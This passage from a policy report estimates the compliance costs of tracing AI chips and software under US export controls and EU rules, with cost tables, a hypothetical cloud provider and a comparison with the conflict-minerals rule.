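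*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a policy memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, says that sending the chips through an American laboratory also lets the United States charge a 25% tariff on them. On a $30,000 chip, the tariff is $7,500, far more than any estimate of the cost of tracing it.

The gap between the time spent on forms and the actual work of compliance is clearer with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. The rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own by half or more, so exporters had to investigate who owned their customers. A law firm's alert, *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*, called these duties "eye-popping," though law firms earn money from helping with them. When BIS suspended the rule for a year, it estimated that exporters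 would file 245 fewer applications. At 29.7 minutes each, that saves 121 hours across the economy. The estimate leaves out ownership searches that didn't lead to an application, which are probably most of them. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027.

The remote access rule of November 2026 has the same problem on a larger scale. If 500 data centers applied for licenses under the rule, the standard time used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would give a total of 248 hours for filling in the forms. That total leaves out the customer checks BIS requires, which begin before the application and continue after BIS grants the license.

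### The European Commission's estimates

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it estimated compliance costs of up to about €29 billion for products with a turnover of €1,485 billion, or roughly 2%. It expected the reduction in security incidents to save between €180 billion and €290 billion a year. The €29 billion covers secure design, testing, documentation and reporting, so only part of it pays for tracing. A company that already builds its software securely would pay much less than one starting from nothing.

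The Commission's 2021 estimate for the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software. It assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop and put the supplier's compliance cost at €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for checking conformity. A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, broke the cost down by task:

| Task | Cost per system |
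|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The first two rows, which are closest to tracing, make up about a quarter of the total. The Commission's own figure is lower partly because it treated human oversight as a cost to the system's users. A company with no quality management system would need another €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to run it.

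The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with ties to the technology industry, used those last figures to claim that a company with €10 million in sales could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, and that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers replied that this misread their work, because many companies already have a quality system, one quality system can serve several products, and most AI products are not high-risk. The study can therefore support a modest or an alarming cost estimate, depending on what a company is assumed to have in place.

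None of these figures covers the documents that developers of general-purpose models now have to write, because the 2021 proposal did not require them.

### Surveys and company statements

The largest numbers in company statements measure lost sales. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge after the government began requiring a license for its H20 chip, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. NVIDIA has an interest in the debate, but these figures come from its financial results, where a false number would have legal consequences. They measure the cost of losing a market, not the cost of serial-number records or location checks, so they don't support a company's claim that tracing would be expensive.

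For software, the Linux Foundation's March 2025 survey on the Cyber Resilience Act, *Unaware and Uncertain*, found that 62% of respondents knew little or nothing about the act. Manufacturers that gave a figure expected it to raise their prices by an average of 6%, compared with the Commission's figure of 2%. The 6% is a weak forecast because people who barely know a law are unlikely to predict its cost well. The foundation also has an interest in the subject, since it hosts many of the open-source projects in question and the SPDX format.

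In the same survey, 46% of manufacturers relied passively on open-source projects to supply security fixes. These companies will have trouble getting records from their suppliers, many of whom are volunteers with no contract and no duty to reply. A manufacturer can write the missing record itself, pay someone upstream to write it, or replace the component.

### Who does the work

| Role | Main recurring work | Cost that is hard to control |
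|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | License applications, checks on direct customers, a location service | Sales held up while BIS decides |
| Server maker | Linking boards to servers, vetting buyers, auditing odd orders | Large orders on hold |
| Reseller | End-user statements, serial numbers, records of onward sales | Buyers who will not name their own customers |
| Cloud provider outside the US | Ownership checks, usage totals, chip inventory | Customers hidden behind intermediaries |
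| Company building on an open-weight model | Component list, licenses, vulnerability reports | Records the original developer never made |

A chip designer can spread the cost of software and lawyers over millions of chips, and foundries have a similar advantage. Some foundries wanted more detailed rules, and BIS wrote its January 2025 foundry rule in response to public requests for additional due diligence procedures. A foundry that follows a set procedure may do more paperwork but be more certain that it has done enough.

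Resellers can less easily afford these checks. A reseller that earns a 5% margin on an eight-GPU server selling for $272,000 (eight times the average value per GPU of Megaspeed's reported imports) would make $13,600. Ten hours of checks at $100 an hour would take 7% of that, but less than 0.1% of the margin on an order for 100 servers. The burden is therefore heaviest on small orders. Exempting them would help honest resellers, but it would also help smugglers, because shell companies that buy small lots are one of the two smuggling routes that Grunewald and Fist modeled for CNAS.

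Cloud providers' compliance costs are the newest. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest, so that linked data centers do not push those customers over the licensing threshold. An operator that did this would have less freedom to move work to idle chips, which would lower utilization. Estimates of paperwork costs would not include that loss.

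For the Dutch company with the garage software, free tools can produce the component list in minutes. Its staff would spend their time on what the tools miss, such as finding a parent model's license or asking a library's maintainer about a flaw. The AI Act estimates for high-risk systems would not apply to it unless it also sold something like the hiring tool.

### Illustration: a cloud provider with 10,000 GPUs

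Suppose a Malaysian-owned provider rents out 10,000 H200s, in 1,250 servers, to 60 customers. Every quarter it signs 15 new customers to replace 15 that leave. Five of the 60 have Chinese parents and five are resellers. NVIDIA requires the provider to run Fleet Intelligence. All the hours below are invented. The false-alarm rate is the 0.1% a week used earlier for location checks, and each alert takes two hours to handle.

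| What the provider collects each quarter | Reason | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-number inventory, with 300 chips checked in the racks | Mandatory only for data centers BIS has approved in advance | 35 |
| Repair papers for about 11 replaced boards | Keeps the inventory accurate | 11 |
| Location results, with explanations for 130 false alerts | NVIDIA's requirement | 260 |
| Owners and intended use of 15 new customers | Remote access rule | 90 |
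| Changes of ownership at 45 existing customers | Remote access rule | 45 |
| Names of the users behind five resellers | Remote access rule, which covers indirect access | 40 |
| Computing power supplied to five Chinese-owned customers, across linked sites | Remote access rule | 20 |
| License papers and a summary for management | Recordkeeping rules and good practice | 20 |
| Total | | 521 |

That is about one full-time employee, and more than twice the 248 hours that 500 data centers would need for their forms by BIS's method. At $100 an hour it costs $52,100 a quarter, or about $21 per GPU per year. If the provider charges $2 an hour per GPU and rents out 70% of its fleet at any time, it takes in about $30.6 million a quarter, so the records cost 0.17% of revenue. (The law does not set a quarterly schedule.)

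False alerts take up half of the hours and are also the least certain estimate in the table. Chips in one building share a network connection, so they may well fail the check together. If false alerts came in groups of ten, each group with a single cause, the provider would spend 26 hours on them and 287 hours in total.

Customer checks could expand because a customer can split a large job among many small rentals, as members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran pointed out. To catch a job divided among ten clusters, they said, regulators might have to cut the threshold to a tenth of its current level. Under the current rule, that would mean about 76 H200s instead of 758. Providers would then have to add up the usage of many more ordinary customers and compare accounts for signs that they were linked. Tang and Tran note that most of those affected would be lawful users, including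 academic researchers and startups.

### A forecast that can be checked

The American conflict-minerals rule is old enough that predictions of its burden can be checked against what happened. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, companies listed on American stock exchanges must investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors. Electronics makers are among the companies most affected, and the work resembles chip tracing because a manufacturer has to ask its suppliers, who have to ask theirs.

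| Who estimated | When | First-year or initial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed rule | 2010 | $71 million |
| National Association of Manufacturers | 2011 | $9–16 billion |
| Tulane University researchers | 2011 | $7.9 billion |
| SEC, final rule | 2012 | $3–4 billion |
| Tulane and Assent Compliance, survey after the first filings | 2014 | $709 million and 6 million staff hours |

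The manufacturers' association opposed the rule, and Assent sells compliance software. If the six million hours in the survey are not already included in the $709 million, and each hour cost $100, the total is $1.3 billion, which is still less than half of the SEC's lower figure.

The SEC's forecast was much less accurate for the number of companies affected than for the cost to each. It expected about 6,000 companies to be affected, at an implied cost of $500,000–667,000 each. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,321 that filed in 2014. Dividing the survey's $709 million among those filers gives about $537,000 each, or nearly $1 million with the hours added. The comparison is rough because the SEC's total included costs to suppliers, while the survey covered only the companies that filed. The filers' own costs were therefore, if anything, higher than forecast.

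A court decision also reduced compliance costs. In April 2014, weeks before the first deadline, an appeals court struck down part of the rule. The SEC then excused most companies from outside audits, so most of the audits included in the forecast never took place.

The spending also produced less information than Congress had hoped for. The Government Accountability Office estimated that 67% of the companies that filed in 2014 could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. None could determine whether the minerals had financed armed groups.

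BIS's figures for AI chips look most like the SEC's first estimate, which left out most of the work of questioning suppliers and grew about fiftyfold after companies commented. Industry's warnings about location checks may resemble the $9–16 billion estimate. For the remote access rule, the most important figure to check is how many data centers will need a license, since the SEC's largest error was in counting who its rule would cover. Morrison Foerster advises companies to send BIS comments, particularly on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

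### License delays and BIS's capacity

The cloud provider in the illustration would take in about $336,000 a day in rent, and keeping its tracing records for a year would cost $208,400. If BIS took one day longer to approve the shipment of its GPUs, the provider would have more revenue postponed than it spends on tracing in a year. Not all of the postponed rent would be lost profit, since the provider may not yet have paid for the chips, but delays of weeks or months would matter far more to it than the cost of keeping records.

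Licensing delays have been long. BIS took an average of 38 days per application in fiscal 2023, the most recent figure Reuters could find in August 2025. By that August, thousands of applications for all kinds of goods were stuck, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The problem persisted in April 2026, when a Bloomberg article summarized in CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) described how staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks could slow the government's own plan to sell more AI chips abroad. The November rule then added license requirements for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, which are important markets for data centers.

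BIS's budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025. The $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 would more than double that, though new licensing officers and investigators need time to learn the work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online platform where companies upload their documents for automatic review, which would save some staff time. They also propose using private auditors, which would shift the cost from BIS to exporters, who would presumably pass some of it on to their customers.

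More tracing also gives officials more reports to read. At the earlier rate of 52,000 false alerts a year for a million chips, BIS would get 520 reports a year even if companies resolved 99% of the alerts themselves. Tang and Tran's working group still thought the main value of location checks was to help an understaffed agency decide which chips to look into first.

### Whether verified location would add to the burden or reduce it

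Trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, told Congress in July 2025 that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "burdensome." According to Transformer, they warned that the bill could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals." Some critics also objected to the original deadline of 180 days, because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. That objection applies to new hardware, but the ping method needs only new firmware, which IAPS thought might take six months. The House committee has since extended the deadline to a year.

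The worry that foreign buyers will turn away from American chips is harder to dismiss. Tang and Tran warn that each added layer of monitoring gives other countries a counterintelligence concern and a reason to build up their own supply. They had mainly China in mind, whose government already discourages purchases of American chips for other reasons. The effect on buyers in Malaysia or Brazil is unknown. Because Huawei's output is limited, many of these buyers have no real alternative yet, so current sales figures would not show the damage even if the industry is right.

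Supporters of location checks think exporters could get looser limits in exchange for using them, and Tao Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how this could work. At the time, a planned exception would have let a company in most countries receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features such as location verification. BIS would approve each chip model once instead of each shipment, and the chip company would have to prove that the feature worked.

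The exception was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has rescinded, so the proposal would need a new legal basis. However, BIS set a precedent for the principle in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Burga reports that all the major American cloud companies now offer and advertise services that meet the standard. Encryption was an easier case because it protects the data wherever it goes, whereas with a location check, BIS only learns that a chip has moved.

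BIS already lets approved data centers receive chips without individual licenses if they keep an inventory log and accept inspections. *Export License Exception Expanded*, a trade-law summary, reports that the agency expects this to reduce the licensing burden on industry. If a license takes 38 days and an operator expects a shipment every month, the saving could easily outweigh the burden of the log and inspections.

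Location alone would probably not earn the same treatment now that BIS must also consider remote users. Verified location could shorten the diversion part of a review, but the ownership checks would take as long as before. BIS could test this at little expense by promising a decision within perhaps 20 days to applicants who offer location checks, then publishing how long applicants with and without the checks waited. Without such a promise, companies that pay for verification now may never get a faster review in return.

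### Small firms, repeated requests and trade secrets

Much of the compliance work stays the same when a provider has fewer GPUs. If the provider in the illustration had 1,000 GPUs instead of 10,000 but the same customers, it would still need about 277 hours a quarter, and its annual cost per GPU would rise from $21 to $111. A small provider could reduce that cost by serving fewer and better-known customers, but this would make it harder for new companies without a track record to rent GPUs.

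Duplicate requests add to the burden, since a server builder may get different questionnaires about the same chips from its supplier, its bank, its customers and an auditor. After the conflict-minerals rule, the electronics industry agreed on one reporting template that a supplier could fill in once and send to everybody. It also arranged shared audits of smelters, because ore from thousands of mines passes through only a few hundred of them. New chips similarly pass through a small number of foundries and packaging companies, but after the sale they spread out among resellers and data centers, so each seller has to ask its own buyers.

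A shared form also works only if companies are willing to fill it in. A reseller that names its customers to a chip designer gives the designer the chance to sell to them directly. A neocloud that runs Fleet Intelligence shows NVIDIA, its main supplier, how many GPUs it has in service, and NVIDIA also sells to the neocloud's rivals. Avellar and Grunewald note that the government keeps export filings confidential, partly for commercial reasons, and suggest a secure platform through which accredited auditors could see the relevant filings. An auditor could then confirm a record for several parties without showing it to them.

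Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation supporting the Chip Security Act, points out that pings need not expose trade secrets. Checks on remote users are far more intrusive because they require customers' names, owners and usage, and sometimes the purpose of their work. Tang and Tran call for clear limits on what cloud providers collect, how long they keep it and who may see it. Writing and enforcing such limits would add to compliance costs, but a provider would lose much more if it leaked its customers' plans.
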